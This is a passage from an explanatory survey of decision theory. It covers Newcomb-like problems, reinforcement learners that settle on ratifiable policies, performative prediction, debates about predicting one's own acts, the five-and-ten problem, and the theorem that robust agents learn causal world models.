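A more practical objection is that the functional decision theorist may be unable to get the model she needs. Researchers can estimate the model for evidential decision theory by recording what similar agents see, do and receive. For causal decision theory, they can assign actions at random, provided the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. For the updateless causal version, they can assign rules. But nobody can run an experiment that changes what a piece of code computes everywhere. The functional decision theorist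 must consider what would follow if a function returned something it does not return, which is like asking what else would be true if 7 × 8 were 54.

MacDermott and colleagues admit they cannot say, even in principle, how such an agent would find out what it needs to know. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), which is sympathetic to the theory, likewise says that its biggest open problem is the lack of any method for detecting these dependencies in raw data. MacDermott and colleagues suggest the updateless evidential theory as a probable substitute, since it makes the same choices in all three problems and needs no logical interventions. This theory seems the most usable of the six for a modeller, but she still needs data on agents' rules, and a single observed choice reveals only part of a rule.

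### What do learners settle on?

The theories assume that the agent already knows how the predictor works. A program that learns from rewards starts with neither that knowledge nor a decision theory. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues asked what such a program learns when rewards and transitions depend on its policy as well as its action. They studied value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

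In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the learner's policy. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. Taking both boxes adds 5. The average rewards are:

| Probability of taking one box | When it takes one box | When it takes both | Policy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
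| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is in the top row. But at every value of p, the learner finds that taking both boxes gives 5 more reward, so it takes both more often. This lowers p, which lowers the reward for either action. A learner that follows its estimates ends up in the bottom row, with half the reward of the best policy.

Bell and colleagues prove that a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, which is one where every action the agent takes is a best action given that it follows that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's chance of choosing a highest-valued action approaches one, and that its value estimates become accurate if its policy converges. In the table, the only ratifiable policy is always taking both boxes. They also prove that at least one ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the policy, though it may be far from the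 best policy.

The result requires accurate estimates for actions that the learner has stopped taking. Without enough exploration, the learner only has to meet a weaker condition, that the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so a learner that stopped exploring early could keep taking one box and collecting 10. Too little exploration could therefore preserve a good policy here, although it left the clinic's program stuck with a bad one.

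In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts the action itself, rather than the policy, with a fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can then represent the problem. The learner averages $990,000 in rounds where it takes one box and $11,000 in rounds where it takes both, so it learns to take one. In an early experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), unmodified learners facing versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma also learned the action with the highest expected utility. Bell and colleagues think their own version, in which the predictor knows the policy, is more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while someone who has its code knows the probabilities.

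The twin dilemma splits into the same two cases. If the twin draws its move separately from the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a best response to itself, so a value-based learner can only settle on defection. If the twin always makes the identical move, the learner gets 2 when it cooperates and 1 when it defects, so it learns to cooperate. The same algorithm can therefore look like an evidential or a causal decision theorist, depending on the correlations within each round of its data.

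### Learners that never settle

Some problems have a ratifiable policy that a learner cannot reach. In one, Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and a man must choose which city to be in. Death predicts the man's policy and picks each city with the probability that the man will be there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half, which is also the best policy. A common type of learner, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimated value except for occasional random exploration. It never chooses the two cities with equal probability, and whichever city it favours becomes the more dangerous one, so it cannot converge.

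A softmax learner chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one, and a "temperature" controls how random its choices are. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of the Death in Damascus problem in which the reward is 10 for avoiding Death, 5 for meeting him in Aleppo and 0 for meeting him in Damascus. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They lowered the temperature at many different speeds, running at least 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds for each. The learner reliably found the best policy when the temperature fell slowly enough, and failed more often when it fell faster.

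Slow cooling does not always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy chooses each action with equal probability, but a learner close to that policy moves away from it. They prove that softmax learners of this kind almost surely do not converge to that policy.

A more natural example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who picks each move with the same probability as the learner. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock would be ideal, because every round would be a draw. But paper beats rock, so the learner switches to paper, then to scissors, and so on. Mixing evenly would be ratifiable but would give an average score of −3 per round. In five runs, an ε-greedy learner switched between moves in ever longer cycles. Bell and colleagues could not prove that learners never settle in this game, so that remains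 a conjecture.

An obvious remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners converge to the policy with the highest expected reward among those they consider. Bell and colleagues think the approach avoids the failures in principle but do not know how practical it is. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that scores candidate policies by their worst-case expected reward. In Newcomb's problem, with 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the other, the agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55.

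This threshold follows from the payoffs. If the predictor's accuracy is α, switching from always taking both boxes to always taking one raises the chance of a full box by 2α − 1 but loses a certain 1, so the switch is worthwhile if 10(2α − 1) > 1. With the original $1,000,000 and $1,000, an accuracy of 0.5005 would be enough. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so their experiment confirms that scoring policies gives the right answer once the agent has the right model, but does not show that an agent could learn that model.

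The agent's behaviour also depends on the source of its reward. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximises the score it gets from an overseer, where the overseer scores each action by its expected utility. The agent uses one decision theory to choose how to get a high score, and the overseer uses another to calculate the score. Which of the two describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation, so if the agent takes both boxes, this may reflect the overseer's decision theory rather than the agent's.

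### Conditioning by design

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, propose agents that deliberately treat their own actions as evidence. Each of an agent's hypotheses is a "universe", which describes the agent's policy and environment together. After every step, the agent uses both its action and its observation to update its beliefs about which universe it is in.

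To plan, the agent needs the probability of each possible observation e after a history h and an action a. Meulemans and colleagues use P(e | h, a) rather than P(e | h, do(a)), which would have the agent learn from observations but not from actions. They call a policy that maximises expected reward under P(e | h, a) an embedded best response. Conditioning on the action lets it affect the forecast both through its effects within each universe and by making some universes more probable than others.

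The twin dilemma shows the difference. Suppose the agent thinks there are two equally likely universes, one in which both copies cooperate and one in which both defect. With do(a), its action is no evidence of which universe it is in, so cooperating is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 and defecting is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. When it conditions on its action, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. If it conditions but is unsure whether its opponent is a copy, and any other opponent would cooperate half the time, it should cooperate when the probability of a copy is above one half.

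As with the clinic's records, conditioning on an action works only if the action has nonzero probability, and here that must hold in every history. Meulemans and colleagues call their version of this requirement a "grain of uncertainty", and a sufficiently wide set of hypotheses will usually meet it.

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for conditioning. It allows forms of cooperation unavailable to an agent using causal decision theory, and it matches current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow causal interventions. The first reason applies only if the agent really does resemble the others it deals with, and the second shows that the design is convenient, not that its choices are better. They left functional decision theory aside partly because it is hard to formalise for sequences of decisions. They prove that if the agent's initial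 beliefs about its policy and its environment are independent, the embedded best response is the same as an ordinary agent's best response. They also prove that a prior favouring simple universes always makes these beliefs dependent, because a universe full of similar agents has a shorter description.

Ortega and colleagues recommended the opposite design, to prevent self-delusions like that of the model choosing between the prize and the frog. The embedded agent has some protection against them because its forecasts converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe. It would then stop treating its choices as evidence after finding the frog about half the time. But in a one-off decision it has only its prior, and convergence is not guaranteed for forecasts about actions it never takes.

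### Performative prediction

Statisticians meet a similar problem when a forecast changes what it forecasts. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) represents this with a function 𝒟(θ), the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. In causal terms, 𝒟(θ) is the distribution after an intervention on θ, so the model has the same role as the decision rule in Newcomb's problem.

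A model is *stable* if it is the best model for the data that it helps to produce. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that such data give no reason to think another model would be better. A model is *optimal* if no other model would have a lower average error when each is tested on the data it would produce. Stability therefore corresponds to ratifiability, and optimality to having the best policy.

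In their coin example, a feature X is either 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. The error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.75, and heads comes up 75 per cent of the time. The optimal model predicts heads with probability 0.83, but heads comes up only 77 per cent of the time. Its probability is less accurate, but its average error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable.

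Repeated retraining on the latest data finds the stable model in this example. Starting from 0.20, θ goes to 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error function is suitably curved and the data do not change too sharply with the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. Outside those conditions, retraining may never converge, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which it converges to the model with the highest error.

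## Can an agent include its own choice in its model of the world?

A person's forecast of her own choice can affect what she chooses, just as a bank's forecast can affect whether a borrower defaults. An observer who knows that a doctor has treated nine in ten similar patients can reasonably assign a probability of 0.9 to her treating the next one. It is less clear that the doctor can assign a probability to her own choice while she is still deciding, or that it would be useful to her.

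In 1977 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends much the same view. It fits a decision node left blank. As Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, explains, it also means that acts have no causes in the diagram the agent uses to choose. Giving an act a parent would mean stating how probable the act is for each value of the parent, and the agent has no such probabilities. (His graphs leave out information arcs.)

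The gap spreads to other variables. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, points out that anyone with a probability for an outcome that depends on the act can work back to a probability for the act. At the clinic, 70 per cent of patients would recover if treated and 55 per cent if untreated. If the doctor thinks that this patient will recover with probability 0.64, her probability of treating must be

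(0.64 − 0.55) / (0.70 − 0.55) = 0.6

So if she has no probability of treating, she can have none for recovery either until she decides.

### Betting on one's own acts

One common way to measure a person's probabilities is to offer her bets. If she would pay at most £6 for a bet that pays £10 if it rains, her probability of rain is 0.6. Only the ratio of price to prize matters, so she should also pay up to £3 for a bet that pays £5 if it rains.

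In Rabinowicz's reconstruction, Spohn argues that an agent's bets on her own acts cannot measure her probabilities for those acts. She has two options, A and B, and prefers B by £4. A bet on A that costs £10 and pays £15 would gain her £5 if she did A, so she should take it and do A. A bet that costs £4 and pays £6 has the same ratio, but would gain her only £2, which is too little to make A worthwhile. She should therefore accept one bet and refuse the other at the same ratio, so the ratio cannot measure a probability. Rabinowicz objects that she must be certain she would do A after taking the first bet, which is itself a prediction about her own choice.

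Levi uses bets differently. Suppose an agent prefers act A to act B, and someone offers her a bet on A, which she can take or refuse whichever act she chooses. Doing A and taking the bet is the best combination at any price below the prize, and it ties for best when the price equals the prize. Her betting would therefore imply a probability of 1 for A. But if she is certain that she will do A, then B is no longer a serious possibility for her, and a theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out. Levi avoids this result by holding that she has no probability for either act.

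Rabinowicz replies that a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he is unsure whether he will change lanes. Likewise, the agent's willingness to do A and take the bet does not show that she would take the bet while unsure whether she will do A. Levi answers that doing A and taking the bet is a single option under her control, which leaves no room for such doubts. He thinks that if she has to consider the bet separately, she is predicting A and no longer deliberating about it.

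The exchange shows that ordinary bets cannot measure these probabilities, because offering the bet gives the agent a new reason to act, but it does not show that there is nothing to measure. Rabinowicz describes an offer that would avoid the problem. The agent agrees to buy or sell a bet on A, whichever the other party demands, and has no idea which it will be. If the price is £6 and the prize £10, buying is worth 10P − 6 to her and selling is worth 6 − 10P, where P is her probability of doing A. One of these is negative unless P is 0.6, so if she guards against the worst case, she accepts only if P is 0.6. The agreement gives her no motive to do A or avoid it, because she doesn't know which side of the bet she will have. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about what the other party wants.

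### Are such probabilities any use?

Spohn also argued, more simply, that people choose the act they like best, however probable it is, so they don't need a probability for the act. Levi agrees, and says he never claimed such probabilities were incoherent in themselves, only that they are useless in deliberation.

Rabinowicz argues that an agent does no harm by assigning probabilities to her own choices. He also argues that a person who had good evidence yesterday about what she would do today still has that evidence when she starts deliberating. The probabilities could also save time, since she need not think hard about an unattractive option she is unlikely to take.

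The philosopher James Joyce gives an agent's beliefs about what she will choose a role in explaining her action, as Liu and Price (2019) describe in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. On his account, an agent comparing her options becomes more confident that she will choose the better one, and she has decided once she is certain. Her confidence helps to cause the act but is never a reason for it. Joyce, like Levi, rejects the argument "I will probably do this, so I should." Because the belief is self-fulfilling, she doesn't need earlier evidence to justify it. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that a deliberating agent can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation between her acts and the state of the world. On this view, the doctor may ignore her record of treating nine in ten.

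Liu and Price think the two sides differ mainly in their use of words. Joyce counts part of an intention as a belief, and his opponents do not. Both sides accept that a deliberating agent does not settle what she will do by weighing evidence about what she is likely to do. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives an example that helps to separate predicting an action from deciding on it. Neuroscientists implant a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She expects to walk because she has evidence that she will, whereas someone who has decided to walk expects it because of her reasons for walking.

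This reconciliation is persuasive for most decisions, but some calculations in causal decision theory need a number for the act. In Newcomb's problem, the theory uses q, the probability that the opaque box is full. If the player thinks that she will take one box with probability p, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, then

q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p)

so a value for q implies a value for p. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem, described this way, is not a proper decision problem. A causal decision theorist can reply that taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is. In other problems, though, the better act depends on p.

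### Ratifiability

Suppose a driver plans to park illegally in either North Street or South Street. South Street is further from her office, and she would pay £10 to avoid the walk. A warden who knows her habits patrols the street where he expects her to park. He is right 90 per cent of the time, and fines her £50 if he finds her car.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for such choices in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. Like a policy, an act is ratifiable if nothing else would be better, supposing that the agent has finally decided on it. Write D* for her decision and D for what she does. Then d is ratifiable if, for every alternative d′,

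E[U | D*=d, D=d] ≥ E[U | D*=d, D=d′]

The right-hand side describes someone who decides on one act and does another, perhaps through a slip. The warden's prediction depends on her decision, so her expected costs are:

| She has decided on | Cost of parking in North Street | Cost of parking in South Street |
|---|---|---|
| North Street | £45 | £15 |
| South Street | £5 | £55 |

Whichever street she decides on, she would do better to park in the other, so neither act is ratifiable.

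Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* mentions that more sophisticated versions of evidential decision theory also require choices to be ratifiable. This requirement changes the theory's advice in Newcomb's problem, where only taking both boxes is ratifiable.

Causal decision theory has its own difficulty with the parking problem. If the driver thinks that she will choose North Street with probability p, the warden is there with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. Her expected costs are then

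North Street: 5 + 40p

South Street: 55 − 40p

At p = 0.5, North Street costs £25 and South Street £35, so she leans towards North Street, which raises p. At p = 0.8, the costs are £37 and £23, so she leans back towards South Street. Both streets cost £30 at p = 0.625. Rabinowicz gives this kind of instability as a further reason to allow probabilities for acts, since without them it is hard to explain why she wavers.

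Joyce's *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* defends the theory against the philosopher Andy Egan's examples, in which people choose among unratifiable acts and know they will regret the choice. Joyce argues that Egan has them make a binding choice before they have processed all the available information about what their acts would cause. For the driver, that information includes what her own leanings indicate about the warden. If she keeps taking it into account, she can settle at p = 0.625, where neither street is better and she may pick either. She will still regret her pick, because deciding on a street gives her evidence that the warden is probably there. Her regret seems to be a feature of her situation more than a fault in the theory, since she has no act that would avoid it.

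### The tickle defence

The driver's leanings are evidence about where the warden is. The philosopher Ellery Eells used the same kind of self-knowledge to argue that an evidential decision theorist can smoke in Fisher's case, where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them a craving (the "tickle"), someone who notices her craving already has evidence that she carries the gene, and choosing to smoke gives her no more.

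Suppose half of all people carry the gene. Carriers have the craving with probability 0.8, and others with probability 0.2. People with the craving smoke with probability 0.9, and those without it with probability 0.1. If someone doesn't know whether she has the craving, smoking is evidence that she carries the gene, because 74 per cent of smokers carry it but only 26 per cent of non-smokers do. If she knows that she has the craving, her probability of carrying the gene is 0.8 whether or not she smokes.

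The general condition concerns the paths in the causal graph. Let D be the act, Y the outcome and T what the agent knows about herself before acting. If T contains no effects of D, and T blocks every path between D and Y that starts with an arrow into D, then

P(y | d, t) = P(y | do(d), t)

provided that each act has positive probability given t. Pearl calls this the back-door criterion. In the example, the only such path runs from smoking back through the craving to the gene and on to cancer, and knowing about the craving blocks it.

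In Spohn's account of Eells's argument about Newcomb's problem, a hidden cause X influences both the prediction and the player's beliefs and desires. X affects her act only through those beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are, so taking one box gives her no evidence that the opaque box is full. Evidential decision theory then agrees with causal decision theory that she should take both boxes.

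The defence fails if a hidden cause also affects the act in another way. Suppose the gene also weakens willpower, so that among people with the craving, carriers smoke with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.6. Among these people, a smoker carries the gene with probability 0.86 and a non-smoker with probability 0.5. Smoking is again evidence of the gene, although it is still harmless. The same happens, to a lesser degree, if she often misjudges whether she has a craving.

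Self-knowledge can even create a correlation between smoking and the gene. Suppose stress also causes cravings and, separately, leads people to smoke. Among people with the craving, stressed people are less likely to carry the gene, because stress may explain the craving. Smoking suggests stress, so it is evidence against carrying the gene. Conditioning on T opens the path between the gene and stress because T contains the craving, a common effect of both.

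Finally, if the agent's beliefs and desires fully determine what she does, and she knows them exactly, then P(y | d, t) is undefined for the acts she won't take, as it is for the doctor who always follows her hunches.

### Spohn's reflexive decision graphs

In Eells's argument, the prediction and the player's state of mind have a common cause. Spohn asks what follows if the predictor detects the player's state of mind itself. He adds a node for this state to the graph, separate from the node for the act, and calls the result a reflexive decision graph.

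He introduces the idea with the toxin puzzle, invented by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention, and she keeps the money whether or not she later drinks. If she leaves the decision until noon, she will have no reason to drink. She can foresee this, so it seems that she cannot honestly form the intention. But suppose she can settle the matter before midnight and refuse to reopen it. Her decision D* then causes both the scan result and the drinking:

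scan ← D* → drinking

Deciding to drink costs a few hours of illness and brings $10,000, so she should decide to drink.

Spohn gives Newcomb's problem the same structure, with an arrow from the player's decision to the prediction and another to her act. Deciding on one box then makes it likely that the opaque box is full. All the arrows are ordinary causal ones, so he concludes that a causal decision theorist should take one box. He does not extend this advice to Fisher's smoker, because her decision has no effect on her genes, but he would if the desire to smoke caused cancer by some route other than smoking. A rational person would then do better not to have the desire.

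A reflexive graph also gives the agent probabilities for her own acts. She knows her present state of mind and can infer from it what she will do. To choose, however, she uses an ordinary graph, which Spohn gets by removing the present decision node. That node was a common cause of the act and the prediction, so he keeps them linked by drawing an arrow from the act to the prediction, although the prediction came earlier. The arrow has to point this way because he also deletes every arrow into the act, along with the act's probabilities. He can therefore keep his 1977 principle for the act she is now choosing while letting her predict her later acts.

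The backward arrow represents an effect of deciding. The ordinary graph has no node for the decision, so the arrow starts at the act instead, but taking one box does not put money in the other. A reader who took the arrow as causal in Everitt and colleagues' sense would wrongly expect that forcing the player to take a particular option at the table could change the prediction.

One objection is that a player may first hear of the boxes after the predictor has acted, when her decision comes too late to affect the prediction. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one box all along, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without having thought about it. He concedes that this may be the weak point of his account. The suggestion also changes what deliberation achieves, since a player who discovers an old commitment is not making the decision that influenced the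 predictor.

A causal decision theorist will also ask why the player should keep to her decision once the prediction has been made. Spohn answers that being decided, by definition, excludes even the thought of reconsidering. This works for a player who can bind herself in that way, but it gives a player who can't no reason to refuse the $1,000.

The predictor's record isn't enough to tell whether Eells or Spohn has the right graph, because both graphs explain why predictions match acts. An experimenter could try persuading players to decide differently before the predictor studies them. The predictions would change if Spohn's graph is correct, but not if they depend only on Eells's hidden cause. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* responds to Spohn by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model, and also concludes in favor of taking one box.

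### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows exactly how it decides may be able to prove what it will do. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this can go wrong when an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent cares only about money, so it should take the $10.

Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 is certain that it will take the $5. Conditioning on taking the $10 then means dividing zero by zero, so the value of taking it is undefined. If the agent reasons by logic instead, the value is arbitrary, because in ordinary logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. For an agent that takes the $5, "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars" are both true.

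Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that acts on such statements. It has access to its own code and to the rule that it keeps whichever bill it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

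1. Suppose that S has a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The program can itself prove this, because it knows its own code.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, S is true", it can prove S.
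6. So S does have a proof. If the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and further reasoning does not help, because taking the $5 makes S true. The program takes the $5 only because its code makes the $10 the default. If it acted on the first proof it found about the two payoffs, its choice would depend on the order of its search.

One repair is to make the program do the opposite of what it proves it will do. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, an online discussion, calls this the chicken rule: if the program proves that it will take the $5, it takes the $10, and vice versa. Suppose that the program's logic proves only true statements. The program can prove that taking the $10 pays $10, so if it could also prove that taking the $10 pays nothing, it could prove that it will not take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10,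 and the logic would have proved a false statement. S therefore has no proof, and the program correctly takes the $10, provided that it searches far enough for proofs about itself. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds that, without such a rule, an adversary could supply the misleading proof.

The drawback is that the program can no longer prove what it will do, much as Levi's deliberating agent must treat every option as a serious possibility. An outsider may also have trouble predicting the choice. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that even full information about a free agent that does not randomise will not always make its action predictable. For example, if a program does the opposite of whatever it is told it will do, a predictor who must tell it the prediction will always be wrong.

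Another approach changes the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two that avoid the obstacle Löb's theorem creates. This could block step 5. But an agent that learned in some other way that it would take the $5 could still correctly say that it would get nothing by taking the $10.

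The program could also occasionally pick a bill at random, so that neither act has probability zero. It could then estimate what the $10 is worth, but only from the times it took that bill by accident. An accidental act can have different consequences from a deliberate one. In Newcomb's problem, a player whose rule is to take both boxes but who mistakenly takes only the opaque box will usually find it empty.

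An influence diagram avoids the problem because it makes the payoff a function of the act and doesn't fix the act. The agent can set D to "take the $10" and read off $10, whatever it might be able to prove about itself. This works only if someone has identified every place where the choice enters the world. Demski and Garrabrant compare a person playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller, with an agent that is part of the world it acts on. That world may also contain copies of the agent's program or predictions of what it will do. Setting the act in one place leaves these copies and predictions unchanged, and Demski and Garrabrant list what to suppose about them as an open problem in decision theory.

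## What does behaviour reveal about the causal model an agent acts on?

An observer can often see an agent's choices but can rarely inspect the model behind them. A doctor who prescribes a drug once could hold any of many beliefs about it, but her choices in many different situations reveal much more about what she believes. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent chooses well in enough altered versions of its environment, its choices determine a causal model of that environment.

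Richens and Everitt argue that the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 establishes only that some best controller responds to a system's state in a fixed way, which is weaker than the common reading that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Even a controller that did the same thing in every state would be responding in a fixed way.

### A switching point

Suppose a clinic has two treatments for an illness that may be mild or severe, with these invented cure rates:

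| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Treatment B | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The doctor can't tell which patients are severely ill. She knows the share of severe cases, s, and gives everyone the treatment that cures more people:

A: 0.8(1 − s) + 0.2s = 0.8 − 0.6s

B: 0.6(1 − s) + 0.5s = 0.6 − 0.1s

A and B each cure 56 per cent at s = 0.4. She uses A when severe cases are rarer than that and B when they are more common.

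An observer who doesn't know the cure rates can change the share of severe cases, tell the doctor the new share and see when she switches. At the switching point, A's advantage in mild cases exactly balances B's advantage in severe ones:

0.6 × (A's advantage in mild cases) = 0.4 × (B's advantage in severe cases)

So A's advantage is two-thirds of B's. The true advantages are 0.2 and 0.3, but the doctor would switch at the same point if they were 0.02 and 0.03.

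To find the cure rates themselves, the observer needs to compare each treatment with something whose effect they already know. Suppose all the patients are mild, and the observer replaces B with a drug that cures a share r of them and tells the doctor what r is. As the observer raises r, the doctor keeps using A until r passes 0.8, which reveals A's cure rate in mild cases. Replacing A instead reveals B's rate of 0.6. Repeating both tests with severe patients gives 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B.

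The doctor's choices can also reveal how common severe illness normally is. Suppose she knows that half of the clinic's usual patients are severely ill. The observer doesn't know this, but does know that she stops using A when 40 per cent of patients are severely ill. The observer fills a ward with usual patients and mild cases, and tells her only the fraction q who are usual patients. She stops using A when q reaches 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The observer can then work out that the usual share of severe cases is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

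Richens and Everitt's proof uses the general form of this calculation. Let Δ be the unknown difference in expected utility between two actions in one situation, and Δ′ the known difference in another. If the agent switches when the first situation has probability q, then

qΔ + (1 − q)Δ′ = 0, so Δ = Δ′(1 − 1/q)

For the ward, Δ′ is 0.2 and q is 0.8, so Δ is −0.05. Among the clinic's usual patients, B's cure rate is therefore five percentage points higher than A's.

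### The theorem

The theorem concerns causal influence diagrams with one decision and one utility node, whose chance variables each have finitely many values. It has four main conditions:

- The decision does not affect any chance variable that affects the utility.
- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the chance variables.
- The diagram includes every common cause of its variables, and the observer knows the utility function.
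- The agent chooses well under every mixture of "local interventions".

A local intervention changes a variable's value in a way that depends only on that value. It might set the variable to a constant, add a fixed amount or swap two values. The observer can therefore describe it without knowing any of the arrows. A mixture applies one of several such interventions, each with a stated probability. The agent must also choose well when the observer hides some of the information the agent usually has.

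An agent's regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus the expected utility of its own. The theorem requires regret of at most δ under each of these interventions. If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine all the arrows and probabilities upstream of the utility. If δ is small, they determine an approximate model, in which the error in each probability is at most γ(δ). This bound is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The approximate graph may lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.

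Richens and Everitt prove this for "almost all" diagrams, meaning the exceptions have probability zero if the probabilities and utilities are drawn from a smooth distribution. An exception can arise when a variable changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average. An agent that maximises expected utility may then have no reason to respond to that variable.

The two treatments can meet the first condition, even though treatment affects recovery, if the observer redraws the problem in the style of Heckerman and Shachter's canonical form, with one variable for whether a patient would recover if given A and another for B. The doctor's choice affects neither variable. It only determines which one gives the patient's actual outcome, and the observer knows that rule. Replacing B with a drug of known cure rate r is then a mixture of two local interventions, which set the variable for B to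 "recovers" with probability r and to "does not recover" otherwise.

### From switching points to arrows

The same method can reveal whether one variable causes another. In an example from Ceriscioli and Mohan's 2025 workshop paper *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, an agent guesses whether a variable Y is 0 or 1 and scores 1 if it is right. The observer wants to know whether another variable, X, affects Y.

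The observer first sets X to 0, and the agent guesses that Y is 0. The observer then mixes in cases where Y is forced to be 1. The agent changes its guess when these make up two-sevenths of the total. If p is the probability that Y is 0 when X is 0, then at that point

(5/7) × (2p − 1) = 2/7

so p is 0.7. When the observer sets X to 1 and repeats the procedure, the probability comes out as 0.1. Changing X has changed Y, so X is a cause of Y. In a larger diagram, the observer would hold the other variables fixed so that only a direct cause could make this difference.

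The full procedure works backwards from the utility. It first finds what affects the variables that directly determine the utility, then what affects those causes, and so on. An online post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the similar intuition that the agent needs the model because it has to account for each layer of causes to keep its utility high despite disturbances.

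The observer needs to measure only the agent's decisions. Richens and Everitt imagine two diseases that nobody can observe directly but doctors can cure. By curing one at a time and watching how a doctor changes her prescriptions for pain relief, a researcher could learn how often the diseases occur together and whether one causes the other.

"Robust agents learn causal world models" tests a simplified procedure for inferring, from an agent's behaviour, which way the arrow points between two hidden variables. Across 1,000 randomly generated environments, the procedure found the right direction in about 90 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent for guessing, even when the agent's permitted regret was 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between its two actions. The agents were simulated by a program that calculated the best action and chose at random whenever the regret limit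 allowed either one. The test therefore shows that the inference tolerates mistakes of this kind, but not that trained systems meet the theorem's conditions.

The doctor's ward shows how regret blurs a switching point. An agent with regret of up to δ may switch anywhere between

q(1 − δ/Δ′) and q(1 + δ/Δ′)

If δ is 0.02, the doctor may switch anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88 instead of at exactly 0.8. The observer's estimate of the usual share of severe cases could then be anything from 45 to 56 per cent. Halving δ halves the range of switching points. But if δ is 0.2, she could prescribe B to everyone in every ward and stay within the limit, and the observer would learn nothing from her choices.

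Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that someone with a slightly inaccurate causal model can use it to find policies whose regret is small, again in proportion to the model's errors.

### The agent has to know what changed

These are pre-policy interventions, because the agent learns of each change and can respond with a new policy. Formally, its policy takes the intervention as an extra input. The theorem does not apply to the clockwork mouse, which always goes right, because the mouse has no such input and does badly when the cheese moves. The theorem also does not apply to a frozen trained policy, unless that policy can receive information about a change and respond well.

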